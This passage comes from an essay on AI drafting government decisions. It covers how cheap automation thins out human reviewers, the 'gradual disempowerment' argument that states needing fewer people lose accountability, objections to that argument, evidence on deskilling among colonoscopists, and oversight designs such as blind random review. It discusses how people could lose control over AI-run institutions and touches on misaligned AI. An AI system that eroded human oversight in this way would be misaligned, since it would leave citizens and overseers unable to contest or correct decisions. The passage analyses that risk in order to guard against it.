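Cheaper software adds to the pressure because it encourages offices to decide more often. A benefits office that used to reassess its million claimants once a year could do so every month. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each case, the office would need 1,250 reviewers. Their pay would probably be its largest remaining cost, and waiting for their signatures would probably be the main cause of delay.

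An extra €5.62 is a small part of a year's housing support, and a wrongful refusal may cost the state more than that in appeals. Governments can afford ten-minute reviews of important decisions, but they are less likely to pay for them if a one-minute review satisfies the law.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect such pressures to weaken people's control over much more than individual offices. They argue that states and economies serve people partly because they need people to function. Citizens influence a state deliberately by voting, but also because it needs them. A state that needs taxpayers, workers and soldiers has reasons to educate people and keep their support. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can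 more easily ignore them.

Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and police officers can refuse an order. If AI replaces them, a government no longer has to consider what they are willing to do. This can happen even if no AI seeks power, because offices want to save money and states fear falling behind their rivals. Elections and oversight boards could continue but have little control over the systems that carry out policy.

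Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight as a possible remedy, but they think limits on AI's influence will mostly be stopgaps. The more value people give up under a limit, the more reason they have to get around it, and countries that keep such limits may lose ground to those that don't.

When the law reserves a decision for a human, the state cannot lawfully refuse anyone without an official, but it may still depend on very few people. For example, a minister might order the asylum office to reject everyone from one country, regardless of their individual claims. If 1,875 caseworkers investigate the claims and write the decisions, and a third of them refuse to comply, the minister has a serious problem, because replacements need months of training and the caseworkers know enough about the files to explain to a court what is wrong. If software drafts the decisions and ten reviewers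 sign them, the minister can replace all ten within a week.

The law requires a human signature in both offices, but only the first office depends on what its officials know and are willing to do. Reserving a decision for a human can therefore preserve the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but only if the official does work that the office would struggle to replace.

However, large human bureaucracies don't always resist. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) notes that a strong bureaucracy can help a new government with harmful aims change policy quickly. It argues that well-designed AI could make public offices more legitimate, for example by keeping clearer and more complete records. Better records would have helped the pharmacist if they had shown his lawyer the score of 58 and the threshold of 65.

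### Objections to the argument

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Ministers and company heads have formal power and could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost it. Unless the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals people don't want, Davidson expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He also thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

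The objection is plausible as a forecast about ministers, but it offers the pharmacist little reassurance. Laws that spread decisions among many officials are useful because they stop a few people from controlling everything. In a separate post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit addresses the hope that aligned AI will solve the problem. The most capable systems will probably come from powerful companies and governments, so "aligned" may mean aligned with those institutions rather than with the person whose case they decide.

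Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. A capable assistant might have told the pharmacist to get a statement from his colleague before the interview, but it could not have changed the threshold unless the office had to respond to what such assistants found.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that gradual scenarios, including this one, count the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the conflict and political mobilisation that could stop it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

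Uber's drivers, who organised and sued, and Poland, which abolished its profiling of the unemployed, are good evidence for this. But the Polish government relied partly on a survey in which many job centres said profiling did not help them. Their staff could give that answer because they still interviewed people every day. If an office employs only a few reviewers who see finished drafts, fewer people will know that something is wrong. Kulveit's post also warns against assuming that some other institution will always step in, because AI may be weakening people's influence over that institution as well.

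Davidson's remaining objection, that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, holds only if they can still take the work back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people may lose meaningful influence as they come to depend on AI and practical ways to contest or replace it disappear. An office could test this by switching off its software for a week. If its officials could not decide even the urgent cases, their legal power to overrule the software would give them little control.

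### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. At those rates, 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 would learn that they had an adenoma.

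The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. The researchers suggest that constant exposure can make doctors less motivated and less focused, according to Scientific American. But the researchers did not assign the AI at random, so other changes could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. A heavier workload might well cause doctors to miss more.

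A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill in doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) of at least five millimetres.

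| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was taken away, neither group's results differed significantly from their results before they used it. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first and last phases, five got better and two stayed about the same. The trial could have missed a small effect, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

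Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may have found different results because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. An official who reviews AI drafts every day is in the Polish doctors' position, and might perform worse on the day the system fails but recover after some weeks without it.

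Neither study shows what happens to officials, and spotting a growth on a screen differs greatly from judging a frightened man's story. The doctors had also learned their work before the trials began, and even the less experienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies. An office that automates most of its work will eventually hire reviewers who have never decided a case from the beginning. These reviewers will have no earlier skill to recover, so they may need to decide some cases without AI as part of their training.

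### Designs that could make a checkpoint bind

Legislators could require more than a signature. The table compares five designs for the office with a million decisions. It assumes that a full examination takes one hour, an appeal takes three hours, and 10,000 people appeal.

| Design | Existing example or nearest rule | Cost | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide a random 1% of cases without seeing the AI's output | Germany's random checks of tax returns | About 6 reviewers | Most individual mistakes stand |
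| Humans decide appeals without AI | France's ban on relying only on an algorithm in an appeal | About 19 reviewers | People who don't appeal get nothing |
| A cap of 48 cases per reviewer per day | The EU's duty on work platforms to employ enough overseers | 94 more posts than one-minute reviews | Reviewers may not use the time |
| The office publishes its override rate | Polish ministry figures on changed profiles | Very little | The rate does not show who was right |
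| People set the rules and thresholds | Canada's sorting rules for complex visitor files | Slower changes | AI may still shape the options |

Random blind review gives the most information for the resources it uses. German law already requires tax offices to fully examine a random sample of returns, and according to Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, staff may not limit these checks to what the program flags. A blind review would also hide the flags from the reviewer. In the asylum office, the reviewer would also need to be free to order an investigation. Otherwise, the review would have the same gap as the pharmacist's file. Doing these reviews would also help some officials maintain their skills.

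Someone has to act on the sample's results. In May 2022 Bavaria's parliament asked the state government to fix defects in its tax risk program, according to the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, the state's audit office.

Blind review would also make override rates more useful. Suppose officials who can't see the AI's output reach a different result in 6% of cases, while those who see it change only 0.5%. The gap suggests that the second group mostly defers to the software. Some of the 6% will be ordinary disagreement between people, so the office should have two officials decide part of the sample separately to measure how often they differ. An override rate published alone is easier to manipulate, because a manager could raise it by telling reviewers to change details that don't affect the outcome.

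Human-only appeals help people like the pharmacist most directly, but the cost could rise quickly. If AI assistants made appeals easy to write and 100,000 people appealed instead of 10,000, the office would need 188 officials to handle them. It would then have a reason to charge a fee or make the form harder, which would favour people with money and lawyers. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque uses the title term for elites' ability to avoid AI and get personal treatment from humans. One of her examples is an American system that flags poor families for possible child mistreatment when they seek publicly funded therapy but doesn't cover families who pay for it privately, and an appeal would not change who enters the system.

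A cap prevents one-minute reviews, but only if the government pays for it. Ten reviewers spending at least ten minutes on each decision could complete 96,000 a year, leaving more than 900,000 people waiting. A cap therefore works best if it covers only refusals and other serious decisions.

Reserving rule-setting for humans lets each human decision affect the most people. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, lets machine learning help identify routine visitor applications, but it sorts the complex ones only by rules developed with its officers. In the invented asylum office, suppose that raising the threshold from 65 to 70 means 40,000 fewer people get an investigation. If reviewers changed 0.58% of results, as the Polish clerks did, they would alter 5,800 of a million decisions. The minister may spend only an afternoon on the threshold, but changing it affects almost seven times as many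 people as the reviewers do.

The minister's choice of threshold also needs safeguards. The minister should see at least one option that a person prepared without the model. The minister should also see the results of a trial in which the office investigated a random sample of low-scoring claims. If many of those claims were well founded, the minister would know that the model's figures were misleading. Publishing the threshold before it took effect would let others object, although applicants might then learn how to score above it.

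Offices have little reason to adopt the expensive designs voluntarily. Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, observes that the people who could impose measures against rubber-stamping are not always the ones asking for them. A court can send the pharmacist's case back but generally can't hire 94 reviewers, whereas Parliament can fund them in the budget. If Parliament reserves a decision for officials without funding the time to make it, the office will decide how many minutes each person gets.
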